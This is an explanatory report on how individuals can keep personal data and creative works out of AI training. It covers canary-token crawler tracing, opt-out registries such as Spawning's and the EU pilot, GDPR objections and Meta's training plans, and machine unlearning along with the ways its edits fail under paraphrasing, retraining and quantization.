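Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, found a way to trace some of what logs don't record. They built 20 websites that gave each visiting crawler different details, such as an invented person's home town, and then asked 18 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot consistently repeated details that only one crawler had received, its answers must have drawn on what that crawler collected.

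Chatbots often repeated details that the researchers had given only to search engines' crawlers. A site owner whose logs showed no AI crawler could therefore still find the site's content in a chatbot's answers. Once a search engine had indexed a site, neither refusing crawlers in robots.txt nor taking the site offline did much to keep its content out of those answers.

The method works because a chatbot with web search can quote a page it has just retrieved. The method would be a poor test of whether a developer trained on the page, since models rarely memorize text that appears only once.

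## Opt-out registries

An opt-out registry is a central list of works, web addresses or people that developers can check and leave out of training. A site's robots.txt file doesn't cover copies on other sites. González Otero points out in *AI and copyright* that it also doesn't help small creators whose work travels as files in emails and messages. With a registry, someone who photographed a friend at a party could opt out once, and every developer that checked the list would skip the photo wherever it turned up.

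The full process has five steps:

1. The friend registers the photo, or a code that identifies it, and refuses training.
2. Whoever runs the registry checks that the friend has the right to refuse.
3. A developer compares the files in its corpus with the list.
4. The developer removes every match before training.
5. The developer reports what it removed, so that the friend can confirm it.

### Matching a picture

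The simplest registries list web addresses. Spawning, the start-up behind ai.txt, chose this method for its Do Not Train registry. Spawning explains in *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* that a developer's software can check the addresses in a dataset such as LAION-5B against the list before downloading anything. However, the picture at an address can change, as in Spawning's example of a link that leads to a picture of a cactus and later to one of a platypus.

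Other registries use fingerprints, which are codes calculated from the file itself. An exact fingerprint depends on every byte, so re-saving a photo at slightly lower quality changes it completely. A perceptual fingerprint records roughly what the picture looks like. A simple version shrinks the photo to a grid nine squares wide and eight high, then records whether each square is brighter than the one to its right. This gives 64 yes-or-no answers, and resizing the photo changes few of them. A developer might count two pictures as a match if no more than five answers differ.

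| Method | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Web address | The file at the registered address | The same picture at any other address |
| Exact fingerprint | Identical files at any address | Copies that a website has resized or compressed |
| Perceptual fingerprint | Resized, compressed and lightly edited copies | Heavily altered copies |

Allowing more answers to differ would catch more altered copies, but also more unrelated pictures. If one unrelated picture in a million matched, checking a single photo against CommonPool's 12.8 billion pairs would produce about 12,800 false matches.

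None of these methods would find a picture of Ines that another guest took at the same party.

### One photo at 20 addresses

Suppose the party photo exists at 20 addresses and a developer has a 90% chance of finding each copy. If the searches are independent, the chance of removing all 20 is 0.9 to the power 20, or about 12%. On average, two copies remain. To have a 90% chance of removing them all, the developer would need about a 99.5% chance of finding each one.

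In practice, the searches aren't independent. If the copies are identical files, a fingerprint will match all of them or none, and the chance of complete removal is close to 90%. If the registry lists copies by address and the friend knows of only 15 copies, the chance is zero.

The leftover copies matter more if Ines is worried about strangers finding her in the corpus than if she is worried about a model memorizing the text. Removing most of the copies makes memorization less likely, but a stranger who downloads the corpus can still find her from a single copy with her name on it.

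### Spawning's registry

Spawning built a search site, Have I Been Trained?, that displays the pictures LAION-5B links to, so that people can see what is in the dataset. Werdmuller (2022), in *Have I Been Trained?*, describes searching the site with a photo of the author's face and finding a match, along with pictures of friends.

Rightsholders could add pictures to the Do Not Train registry from the search results or through a browser extension. Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* explains that they could also register a whole website by entering its domain. Spawning made a software package for developers, Data Diligence, that checks the registry and several other opt-out signals as it downloads each file. Spawning's *Reflections on the Hamburg Court's Ruling on LAION* defends this timing, arguing that developers sometimes download the files months or years after someone compiled the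 dataset.

Spawning doesn't say how many works the registry holds in its account of the system. The number would be hard to interpret because a photo at 20 addresses needs 20 entries. TCAI, a US group that campaigns for AI transparency, links the registry with Stability AI, a developer of Stable Diffusion. Developers are free to ignore the registry, and its status now appears uncertain. *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, a profile in an online catalogue, describes the public site as under maintenance and dates its latest update to September 2025. Spawning has also moved into supplying training data, with a tool for curating material that doesn't infringe copyright.

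A list kept by Common Crawl could reach many developers at once. In September 2025, Common Crawl (2025) published every legal opt-out request it had received, explaining that many users of its data didn't know about them. It has since marked the announcement as obsolete.

### The EU's plans

The EU is considering a public registry. In July 2026, a study for the European Commission found that one was technically feasible and recommended a pilot (Preiss, 2026, *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs*). The European Union Intellectual Property Office (EUIPO), which registers trade marks, would run a central search tool. National bodies and collecting societies, which manage rights for groups of artists, would handle registrations.

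The study favours the International Standard Content Code (ISCC), which combines several fingerprints of a file, including exact and perceptual ones. According to Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, the code can still match a work after compression, cropping or minor edits. The friend could calculate the code in a web browser without uploading the photo.

The best evidence that opt-out registries could work comes from CommonsDB, an EU-funded pilot that uses the ISCC to list works that are out of copyright or openly licensed. Keller and Posth (2026), in *From a Registry to a Registry Ecosystem*, report that it holds over 6.6 million declarations. That is about one for every 1,900 pairs in CommonPool. McCarthy (2026), in *Reflecting on the CommonsDB Final Conference*, reports that a full copy of the list runs on a Mac mini, so developers could check files on their own machines. But the declarations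 give permission to use works, and they come from museums, archives and similar institutions, which have little reason to make false claims. The pilot therefore didn't test what happens when people dispute a refusal or when developers would prefer to ignore one.

Proving ownership is a harder problem. CommonsDB requires a digital signature, which shows who made a declaration but not whether it is true. According to Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*, the EU registry would not "adjudicate ownership". Light checks may be enough for refusals, since a false refusal usually deprives a developer of only one work among billions. They would be riskier if the registry also recorded permissions, because a stranger could offer someone else's photos for training.

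Keller and Posth argue for many registries that share their records, rather than a single central database, because the organisations closest to the works are best placed to check claims and correct errors. The EUIPO would certify the registries and provide one combined view. STM, a publishers' association, objects in *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry* that a registry would be expensive and would not settle whether AI companies comply.

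The AI Act's rules on respecting refusals could give an EU registry more force than Spawning's. The Commission is separately seeking agreement on a list of opt-out methods that developers must follow, according to CMS's *AI Training vs Copyright* (2026). If a registry were on that list, developers would presumably have to check it. But the first workshop, in June, ended in disagreement and the Commission postponed the second, according to Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI*, a technology industry article that argues for relying on robots.txt.

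In September, a Commission official announced plans for a registry pilot with the EUIPO. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) also calls for an EU registry. It was written for a wider copyright consultation that closed on 3 November. The UK considered a similar registry and shelved its plans after creators said that opting out across many platforms and copies would be impossible.

### Newton-Rex's case against opting out

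Ed Newton-Rex, a composer and former Stability AI executive, thinks no registry can fix opt-outs. His main objections in *The insurmountable problems with generative AI opt-outs* (2024) are that most people don't know they can refuse and that their work spreads to places they don't control. When the music library AudioSparx let its members opt out of a training deal with Stability AI, only 10% did. Yet in a poll of 4,274 songwriters, composers and music publishers in Australia and New Zealand, 95% said developers must ask permission.

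These were different groups, and some AudioSparx members may have liked the deal. But Newton-Rex also cites reports that many teachers on the course platform Udemy heard about an opt-out only after it had closed. Even people who hear in time face a lot of work. Newton-Rex's own music and writing are spread across more than a dozen websites, newspapers and streaming services, and he would also have to register each new piece.

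A registry fingerprint covers every recognisable copy of a work, including copies the owner has never seen, and the owner can change a refusal by editing one record. Under the EU study's design, organisations could also import records in bulk, so a collecting society could register its members' entire catalogues. That would protect members who had never heard of the registry, but the society would be deciding for them, much as Shoptet does for its shops.

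Newton-Rex anticipated the use of fingerprints and argued that they miss too much: altered copies, bootleg concert recordings, lyrics within a song, and screenshots of text. Wolters Kluwer claims that the ISCC survives cropping and minor edits, which would resolve only some of these problems, and neither gives error rates. A newspaper might therefore get its articles removed as web pages while screenshots of them stay in the corpus.

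Newton-Rex concludes that developers should have to get permission first. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief funded by Meta, Biga (2026) defends opt-outs, arguing that developers would otherwise need a licence for every piece of content. Biga accepts that any rule trades creators' interests against developers', and says opt-outs need clear criteria for when a refusal is valid. A registry could help provide those criteria, but it wouldn't make more people aware that they can refuse.

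### California's list of people

Almost all these registries list works, but California has one that lists people. The Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened in January 2026, lets residents send a single deletion request to every registered data broker, a company that collects and sells personal details. CalPrivacy, the state's privacy agency, puts the number of brokers at over 650 in its *DROP FAQ* (2026).

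A resident enters a name, phone number and email address, and can add identifiers for a phone or car. DROP converts these into hashes (scrambled codes that are always the same for the same input). Each broker hashes its own records the same way, deletes those that match and reports the result. The resident can then see whether each broker deleted the data, found no record or claimed an exemption. *California's Privacy Delete Button* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the request repeats every 45 days, so people don't have to ask again when a broker buys new data.

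By early October, over 550,000 Californians had signed up. CalPrivacy says that at least one broker had deleted data for 99% of them, and more than 100 brokers had done so for 70%. These deletion figures rely on brokers' own reports but are still far better evidence of removal than any AI registry offers. Although signing up is free and takes one request, only about 1.4% of the state's 39 million people had done so, which supports Newton-Rex's point about awareness.

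DROP wouldn't work for AI training unless the law changed, because brokers can keep publicly available information. The newspaper story about Ines and most of the other material in a web corpus could fall under that exemption.

### Giving a name or face to be left out

To join a registry that lists people, Ines would have to supply the kind of information she wants developers not to have. The registry would need her name, her forum username, and perhaps her home town and employer. If she wanted developers to find uncaptioned photos of her, it would also need a picture of her face.

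Hashing the entries in a registry gives them limited protection. There are fewer than 10 billion possible US phone numbers, so someone who has the hashed list and knows the hashing method could hash every possible number and look for matches. Private set intersection, a cryptographic technique, is safer. In one version, the registry and the developer each scramble their own list with a secret key, exchange lists, and scramble the list they receive. An entry on both lists ends up with the same code because the order in which the keys are applied doesn't matter. The developer can then find its matching records without learning who else is on the registry's list.

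This works for email addresses because they match exactly. Two photos of Ines's face never match exactly, so software has to judge whether they are similar enough, which is slower and leads to mistakes. The developer would also have to run face recognition on everyone in its corpus to find the few people who had refused. Blurring every face would avoid the need to identify anyone, but CommonPool's blurring missed more than 100 million images.

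Keeping someone out of future datasets requires keeping a record of them. CalPrivacy's *California Expands Privacy Protections by Strengthening Deletion Rights* (2026) describes a new state law that, from January 2027, lets businesses keep a "suppression list" so that they don't add people's details again after deleting them. An AI developer would need a similar list for people who opt out.

### How registries do on the five tests

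Opt-out registries are most useful for making refusal easier, provided that every developer uses them. They are weakest at giving notice, because a search site such as Have I Been Trained? can show people what is in a dataset only if they think to look.

If Ines appears in a friend's party photo, a registry of works lets the friend decide whether the photo can be used for training, while a registry of people would let Ines decide. But someone would have to decide whether politicians could use a registry of people to remove news stories about themselves. Spawning's registry only lets people refuse training, not allow some uses and refuse others. An EU record could include more detailed terms, but developers would still have to be able to follow them when training a general-purpose model.

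It is hard to check whether an opt-out has had any effect. Developers who compare their files with a local copy of the registry's list don't have to reveal what is in their corpora, but the registry then has no record of the matches. Anyone can repeat the comparison on a public dataset such as CommonPool. For a private corpus, someone who has opted out would have to trust the developer's report unless a regulator could inspect the files.

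## How an individual can object to training

Under the GDPR, a person can write to a company that trains on their data and object, even if the data is a photo that someone else took and uploaded. This right doesn't depend on owning anything, whereas only site owners control robots.txt and most opt-out registries serve rightsholders. Whether the company has to comply depends on its legal ground for using the data, which for scraped training data is usually legitimate interest.

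### The legitimate interest test

Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR lets an organisation use personal data without consent if it meets three conditions:

1. The organisation, or someone else, has a legitimate interest in the use. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real, not speculative.
2. The use is necessary for that interest. It isn't necessary if a less intrusive method would work equally well.
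3. The interests and rights of the people in the data don't outweigh the organisation's interest. Lawyers call this the balancing test.

AI developers can usually meet the first condition. The EDPB accepts building a chatbot or a fraud detector as a legitimate interest. *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, cites a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice found that even a purely commercial interest can qualify.

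Developers have a harder time showing that a broad crawl is necessary, because they could often collect less. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) suggests narrowing the collection criteria, using synthetic data, or replacing names with placeholders.

Most of the argument is about the balancing test. The more private the data, the more it counts against the developer, and children's data counts especially heavily. The EDPB also considers effects on people who never appear in a model's output. For example, patients may stop writing frankly on forums if they think a model could identify them.

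People's reasonable expectations also matter, and they depend partly on whether the site tried to keep crawlers out. The EDPB says that, as a rule of thumb, people are more likely to expect others to reuse data they made visible to everyone themselves. Under this rule, training on Ines's forum post is easier to justify than training on the newspaper story or the party photo, which other people published.

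Two EDPB examples show that a developer's precautions affect whether it can rely on legitimate interest. A company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, and takes no steps to protect the data or prevent misuse, can't. A company building a text model generally can if it uses only freely accessible material that the data subjects have clearly made public, respects copyright refusals, limits memorization, helps people exercise their rights and publishes its sources. A developer that trains on the whole web doesn't fit the second example, because much of what the web contains about people was posted by someone else.

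### Ines's operation

The forum post has extra protection because it describes Ines's health. The GDPR prohibits using data on matters such as health, political opinions and sexual orientation unless a specific exception applies. Legitimate interest isn't one of the exceptions, but there is one for data that people have manifestly made public themselves. A developer could argue that this exception covers a post on an open forum.

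Developers also collect health data by accident. In these cases, the EDPB draws on a 2019 judgment that applied the prohibition to search engine operators only within the limits of their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A developer that wants similar treatment must try to filter out sensitive data before collecting it, delete what gets through, and stop the model from revealing any that remains. It should also delete sensitive data when the person concerned sends a request that plausibly identifies the data. Ines may therefore do better to point out that the post is about her health than to rely on an ordinary objection, which the developer can try to outweigh.

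### What Article 21 requires

Under Article 21(1), people can object at any time to a use of their data based on legitimate interest, on grounds relating to their particular situation. The organisation must then stop that use unless it needs the data for a legal claim or can demonstrate compelling grounds that override the person's interests. If the data is used for direct marketing, people can object without giving a reason, and the organisation must always stop.

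Suppose Ines writes to a developer to say that her colleagues at the hospital could connect the forum post with her. She doesn't have to prove that anyone has. The developer has to show that its reasons for keeping the post are stronger, which would be difficult because a single post makes almost no difference to a model.

The developer is more likely to reply that it can't find Ines's data. The GDPR's exemption for organisations that don't need to identify people covers only Articles 15 to 20, so it doesn't remove the right to object. But in practice, Ines would still have to supply her forum username or the address of the post, and send a separate objection to every developer that might have her data.

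If a developer refuses an objection, the person who made it can complain to a data protection authority. These authorities have taken few cases about AI training, and some of their decisions haven't lasted. Italy's authority fined OpenAI €15 million, but a court in Rome overturned the fine in March 2026.

### Objecting before collection

An objection is most useful before training, when a developer can still leave the data out. The EDPB's draft suggests that developers offer a "discretionary and prior right to object", which appears to mean one that people can use in advance without giving reasons. A developer could also keep an opt-out list. For example, Ines would give the developer her health forum username, and its crawler would skip her posts there.

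This is narrower than the registries artists want, because each list would belong to one developer and cover only the sites a person names. It would work well for the forum post but do little about the party photo, because Ines has no username on the photo-sharing site and may not know the photo is there.

Both ideas are optional. The EDPB lists them among the measures a developer can add when people's interests would otherwise outweigh its own. Adding them can still determine whether training is lawful, because a developer that fails the balancing test and adds no measures can't rely on legitimate interest. The measures must also go beyond what the law already requires, so just accepting Article 21 objections shouldn't count.

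### Meta's first attempt, and its second

In 2024, Meta told European users that it would start training AI on Facebook and Instagram posts from 26 June, and that they could object. Hamburg's data protection authority advised users who did not want this to object before that date (HmbBfDI, 2024). The Austrian privacy group noyb filed complaints about the plan in 11 countries.

Ireland's data protection regulator, which supervises Meta in the EU, questioned the plan's legal basis and lack of transparency. Meta then postponed the plan, according to Ísland.is, the Icelandic government's website.

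Meta returned in spring 2025 with a simpler objection process. It notified adult users in Europe and set 27 May as the start date for training. It planned to use everything public on adults' profiles, including old posts, comments, photos, videos and captions. TechRadar's *Meta AI non-compliant with GDPR* (2025) reported that Meta also planned to use people's interactions with its AI. On 14 May, noyb sent a cease-and-desist letter demanding that Meta ask for consent instead.

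Forbrukerrådet (2025), Norway's consumer council, complained that Meta's 27 May deadline for objections contradicted the right to object "at any time". Meta could still accept later objections, but HmbBfDI (2025) explained that these would only keep someone's data out of future training and couldn't undo training that had already happened. The council also argued that people who had posted years earlier could not have expected Meta to train AI on their posts.

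### The Cologne ruling

A consumer association in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne for an urgent injunction against Meta. The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before training was due to start.

Meta's stated economic interest was to develop and sell a conversational AI product, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). The court accepted this interest and found that Meta's plan also met the other two conditions. The law firm Rouse reports that the court gave weight to users' ability to keep their data out by making their posts non-public or by objecting. The court also noted that the training data would not include direct identifiers such as names, email addresses and postal addresses. Users had known about the plan since the previous year, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*.

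The law firm Freshfields (2025) finds the ruling convincing and consistent with the Irish regulator's assessment and an opinion the EDPB issued in December 2024. The consumer association's head, Wolfgang Schuldzinski, said there were still "considerable doubts" about whether the training was legal. The judgment is final, but it settled only the urgent application, and either side could still bring a full case.

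Meta's objection form let some people keep their posts out of training, and the ruling also treated the form's existence as part of the justification for training on the posts of everyone who didn't use it. That reasoning is sound only if most people who would object know about the form and can use it easily. It is also hard to reconcile with the EDPB's later draft, unless the form offered more than Article 21 already required.

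### What German users wanted

noyb (2025) commissioned the Gallup Institute to survey 1,000 Meta users in Germany. Only 7% wanted Meta to train AI on their data. MLex's *Meta’s AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025) adds that 66% didn't want this and that 27% hadn't heard of the plan.

noyb presents the survey as evidence that the training went against users' reasonable expectations. It is better evidence about what people want. Someone can expect a company to do something and still dislike it, and nearly three-quarters of these users had heard what Meta was going to do. The survey's strongest support for noyb comes from the 27% who hadn't heard, because they had no chance to object.

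Nobody seems to have published how many users objected. If they objected at the same 10% rate as AudioSparx's musicians, about 660 of every 1,000 users would oppose the training and 100 would have refused it. CERRE expects most people not to use a right to object to AI training, because opting out takes the same kind of attention that already makes people tired of consent requests.

CERRE cites the legal scholar Philipp Hacker, who observes that people typically don't expect developers to train on what they put online. CERRE replies that courts should also consider the law when judging expectations, so that compliance with the AI Act would count in a developer's favour. This would give companies a clearer standard to meet, but a developer could then count as meeting people's expectations by following rules that few of them have heard of.

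### The account holder and the person in the photo

If Ines's friend also posts the party photo publicly on Instagram, the friend and Ines have different ways to keep it out of Meta's training data.

| | The friend, who posted the photo | Ines, who appears in it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding out | Meta notifies the friend as a user | Meta notifies Ines only if she has an account, and doesn't tell her about the photo |
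| Making the photo non-public | The friend can change the setting | She has to ask the friend |
| Using the objection form | Covers the friend's own posts | Covers her own posts, if she has an account |
| Objecting to this photo | The form is enough | She has to find the photo and write to Meta about it |

CoinGeek reported in 2024 that users who opted out had no control over data in other people's posts and photos. Article 21 protects anyone whose personal data a company uses, no matter who posted it. Ines could send Meta a link to the photo and object to the use of her face for training. A general request to leave her out would raise the same face recognition problem as a registry of people.

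The Cologne court's reasoning is weaker for Ines than for her friend. The controls it relied on, privacy settings and the objection process, work mainly for people deciding about their own posts. Removing names from the data also doesn't remove faces from photos.

### New terms in October 2026

In October 2026, Meta changed its terms for business accounts. Cole (2026), in *If You're In the UK or EU, Here's How to Object*, reports that the new terms let the company use content from websites connected to those accounts for several purposes, including training. If a photographer connected their site to a business account, Meta could claim permission to train on the clients' portraits, even though none of the clients had agreed.

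After a backlash, Meta moved the start date from 30 October to 20 November. It also removed the word "train" and limited the permitted uses to advertising and business products. Cole thinks the terms still give the company plenty of freedom to develop products with the data.

Two Instagram users in the UK and EU said they objected to training by opening the app's privacy centre, choosing the option to object and filling in a form explaining why. Meta emailed both to say it had approved their objections. Neither user reported having to argue about compelling grounds, though two cases are too few to show how Meta treats objections in general.

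Cole, whose accounts are based in the US, couldn't see the option to object at first. It appeared when she used software that made her seem to be in London, but the form then returned an error saying that it was only for people in certain regions. The same thing happened when she appeared to be in Belgium. Meta may be checking where a person created the account, and Cole has asked it to clarify.

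### Messages that other people sent

AI agents create a similar problem in private conversations. An agent carries out tasks for a user, and many people connect one to their email or messages. If Ines's friend does this, the agent can read everything she has written to the friend.

On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced that several companies had planned to train models on private messages obtained through agents and similar tools, but had now agreed not to. In its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), the commission calls such training a serious intrusion that does not comply with the GDPR. One of its concerns was that people writing to an agent's user probably wouldn't know about the agent or that it could read their messages.

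An objection form couldn't have solved this problem, since people can't object to something they don't know about. The user's consent wouldn't have been enough either, because the conversation also includes someone else's words. The regulator's intervention protects Ines without her having to do anything. However, the regulator didn't name the companies, so outsiders can't check whether a particular company is keeping its promise.

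The commitments on private messages don't cover public posts. The regulator reminded people that they can opt out of other training and encouraged them to read companies' policies. It is still talking with the companies about health data and other sensitive information.

### The EU's plan to change the right

The European Commission proposed a new Article 88c of the GDPR in November 2025, as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The article would state that developers can rely on legitimate interest to build and operate AI, unless another law requires consent or people's interests outweigh the developer's. In return, developers would have to give people an unconditional right to object.

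The member states, negotiating through the Council of the EU, took time to agree. In their April 2026 draft they opposed the new article, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The article was back by early October. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*, reports that several states had pushed for a right to object and that the latest draft referred to Article 21. Spain still wanted companies to justify using real data, while Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia disliked putting a rule for one technology into a law meant to apply to all technologies.

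The Council agreed on its position on 21 October. Its text keeps legitimate interest as a ground for AI training but refers to the existing right to object, which is conditional.

| | Must the person give grounds? | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| Current law, Article 21(1) | Yes | Yes, if it shows compelling grounds or needs the data for a legal claim |
| Commission's proposal | No | No |
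| Council's text | Yes, as under current law | Yes, as under current law |

The difference between the Commission's version and the Council's may be small for one person with a good reason to object. It would matter more if a patients' association organised objections for thousands of members. Under the Commission's version, they could all send the same sentence, but under the Council's, each member would need grounds based on their own situation.

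noyb's *AI* (2026) calls the Council's decision a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. The group argues that the text would make almost any use of personal data for AI automatically lawful, including decades-old data and data about people who have never been a company's customers. It adds that the reference to Article 21 achieves nothing, because Article 21 would apply anyway.

That overstates what the text does, if Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, is right that the balancing test remains because it is part of the legitimate interest ground. The reference to Article 21 may also add something, because under the Council's text the right to object would cover AI training on any legal ground, whereas Article 21(1) now covers only some grounds. For training based on legitimate interest, though, noyb is right that the reference adds little.

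EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, criticized the Commission's version more cautiously, warning that people could read the article as a presumption that large-scale reuse of data is legal, which would make objections ineffective. This seems plausible. A regulator could still use the balancing test against a developer, but the developer could point to an article written to permit what it was doing.

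CERRE supports stating in law that developers can rely on legitimate interest. It argues that legal uncertainty has held back AI development in Europe and hurts small companies most, because large ones can afford the lawyers. Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla were among the organisations that gave CERRE's project support or input, but they are not responsible for its conclusions.

In response to the charge that the Commission's proposal weakens people's rights, CERRE points out that anyone could object unconditionally. But CERRE also doubts that the right should be unconditional, because developers may have compelling reasons to continue, and it predicts that most people won't use the right. Its defence therefore relies on a safeguard that it has little confidence in and that the Council has since removed.

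The Council's text also addresses sensitive data such as Ines's medical details. According to Cornelißen, a training corpus could contain such data only incidentally, and developers would have to delete any they found. If deletion was technically impossible, they would have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and negotiations with the Council can start only after that. Of its two lead negotiators, Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rejects any compromise on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants real deregulation. By October they were working through more than 1,500 amendments.

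### The United States and India

Most people in the US have no comparable right. State privacy laws mainly let residents refuse the sale of their data or its use for targeted advertising, and they generally don't cover information already public. An American in Ines's position could ask a developer to leave out the newspaper story, but the developer could usually ignore the request. Companies can offer Americans the objection form they offer Europeans, but Cole's experience suggests that Meta has chosen not to.

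Under India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023), a company generally needs a person's free, specific and informed consent, which the person can later withdraw. The Act lists exceptions, such as medical emergencies and some government services, but has no general ground like legitimate interest. The government published detailed rules in November 2025 and gave companies 18 months before the main duties apply, so there is little evidence yet of how the law affects AI training.

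India's Act doesn't cover personal data that people publish themselves. If it applied to Ines, a developer could train on her open forum post without asking, but would normally need her consent for the newspaper story and the party photo. The EU also gives people less protection for what they publish about themselves. Publishing the data can count against them in the balancing test and can lift the ban on using sensitive data, but the rest of the GDPR still applies, so they can still object to a use based on legitimate interest. On paper, India's rule is much better for people who appear in other people's posts, but a developer that can't tell who is in the photo can't ask for consent, so it would have to leave the photo out or find an exemption, such as the one for research and statistics.

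## Removing a person after training

Suppose Ines's objection reaches a developer a month after it finished training a model. The developer can delete her pages from its corpus, but the model has no entry for her to delete. In its draft guidelines, the EDPB accepts that developers can't easily delete personal data from a trained model with current techniques. From weakest to strongest, the developer's options are to block her name in the model's output, leave her pages out of the next model, edit the current model, or retrain it without her pages.

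What the company would need to do to satisfy Ines depends on what she objects to. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) distinguish removing data from a model from suppressing it in the output, and argue that neither guarantees the other. If Ines objects because nobody asked her, hiding her name doesn't help, since the company is still using her data. If she worries that a colleague will ask a chatbot about her back, removing her pages may not help either, because the model could still generate a guess.

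### Blocking the name

An output filter checks a model's answer before the user sees it. The simplest kind replaces any answer containing Ines's full name with a refusal. A more elaborate kind uses a second model to detect answers about her. Developers can also filter users' questions or give the model a hidden instruction not to discuss her.

A filter that blocks answers containing a person's name is inexpensive and can start working within days. But the developer has to keep the details it is trying to hide, and the filter also blocks answers about everyone who shares the name. It would miss an answer that described the person without the name, such as "the hospital worker quoted in the strike story". Because the filter is part of the chatbot service and not the model, anyone who downloads the model's parameters can run the model without it.

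Suppression has a legal precedent. In 2019, the EU's Court of Justice required Google to act on people's requests by hiding links in its European search results, without necessarily deleting the underlying data. Privacy World objects that a search engine can reliably undo the harm to one person this way, whereas a filter only hides a model's data. But delisting also leaves the linked page online, so the two are more alike than the objection suggests. The objection is stronger on reliability, because a search engine only has to drop a particular link, while a filter has to recognise every way of stating a fact.

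### Leaving the pages out of the next model

The developer can delete Ines's pages from its corpus before it trains another model. This adds little expense beyond that of finding the pages and keeping a suppression list, because the developer will pay for the next training run anyway.

The current model doesn't change, and neither do copies that other people have downloaded. The next model could also pick up some of what the current model learned if the developer trains it on the current model's output.

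### Editing the model

Unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if certain data had not been in its training corpus. Retraining without the data does this exactly, so researchers look for cheaper approximations. According to Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, most methods that train the model further combine a measure of how well it has forgotten some texts with a measure of how well it still predicts others. One of the simplest, gradient difference, works like this:

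1. The developer collects a forget set, such as the pages about Ines, and a keep set of other text.
2. The model predicts the tokens in a sample from each set. The loss on a token is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave it. If the model gives "back" a 60% chance after "Ines had an operation on her", the loss is 0.51. At 1%, it is 4.61.
3. A training program computes J = −a × (loss on the forget set) + b × (loss on the keep set), where a and b are weights the developer chooses.
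4. The program adjusts the parameters slightly to lower J. This makes the forget set less likely and the keep set more likely.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 until the developer decides that the model has forgotten enough.

The choice of weights can determine whether an update counts as progress. Suppose an update cuts the chance of "back" from 60% to 1% but raises the loss on the keep set from 2.0 to 2.3. With both weights at 1, J falls from 1.49 to −2.31, so the update counts as progress even though the model has become worse at predicting other text. With b at 20, J rises from 39.49 to 41.39, so the program would reject the update.

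Gradient ascent, an older method, doesn't use the keep set. It has no natural stopping point, since a probability can always get smaller, and it can ruin the model's writing. Negative preference optimization (NPO) pushes less hard on each example as its probability falls. In one NPO experiment that Xu and colleagues describe, giving the keep set more weight improved both forgetting and general ability up to a point, but further increases weakened the forgetting.

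Editing a model takes much less compute than retraining it because the program works on a small set of texts instead of trillions of tokens. The difficulty is deciding what to put in the forget set. Staufer (2025) points out in *What Should LLMs Forget?* that existing methods assume the developer already knows which facts the model has stored about someone. Staufer's test for finding these facts covers 243 kinds of personal fact. In a trial with 200 people and 15 models, larger models memorized more, and the models memorized more about people with a bigger web presence.

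A person may also want a model to forget some facts about them and keep others. For example, someone might want it to forget her operation but not her part in a strike. *FAME* (2025), a benchmark, tests this kind of selective forgetting with invented actors who each have 20 separate facts.

### How well the edits hold up

*OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight methods on TOFU, a benchmark in which models learn about invented authors and then have to forget some of them. SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO, came first. But Xu and colleagues note that gradient difference moves ahead if the score leaves out privacy, because that method strongly suppresses the forgotten material but produces a model unlike one that never saw that material. This could be a problem for someone like Ines, since unusual behaviour around her name may reveal that she asked for removal.

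Rephrasing the questions can undo much of the apparent forgetting. Dorna and colleagues cite a study in which paraphrases raised the scores of supposedly unlearned models as much as tenfold. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used indirect questions, such as which continent a person's country is in when the model is meant to have forgotten the country. One method, PALU, cut a model's accuracy on direct questions by 80% but had no effect on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence.

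Maharjan and Liu (2026), in *ShadowBench*, edited models to forget Elon Musk, then described him without naming him and asked the models to pick out another fact about him. Qwen3-8B, an open model that writes out its reasoning, still answered correctly 58% to 69% of the time, and its reasoning named Musk in at least 89% of cases. Llama 3 8B forgot more, but its accuracy on questions about related people, which the edits were supposed to preserve, fell to between 37% and 52%.

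For little-known people, the edited models never named the person in their reasoning but still answered 60% to 90% of the questions correctly. The questions were multiple choice, so some of those answers may be lucky guesses. Even the little-known people had Wikipedia articles of at least 15 sentences, so a model has probably stored much less about Ines.

Further training can also bring back removed knowledge. Dorna and colleagues trained edited models on the forgotten material again and compared them with a model that had never seen it. Many of the edited models learned it faster, which suggests they had kept traces of it.

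The most practical problem is compression, since many people compress models to run them on cheaper hardware. Quantization, a common method, stores each parameter with fewer bits. Four bits allow only 16 values. If those values are 0.1 apart, an original parameter of 0.32 and an edited one of 0.34 both become 0.3, and the edit disappears. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) reports a case in which a compressed model retained about 89% of the knowledge it was meant to forget. Unlearning methods are vulnerable because they try to change the parameters as little as possible, to avoid damaging the rest of the model.

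Qian and colleagues measured how many of the successfully suppressed answers to direct questions returned after compression:

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 86% | 80% | 78% |
| NPO | 82% | 82% | 87% |
| PALU | 4% | 51% | 0% |

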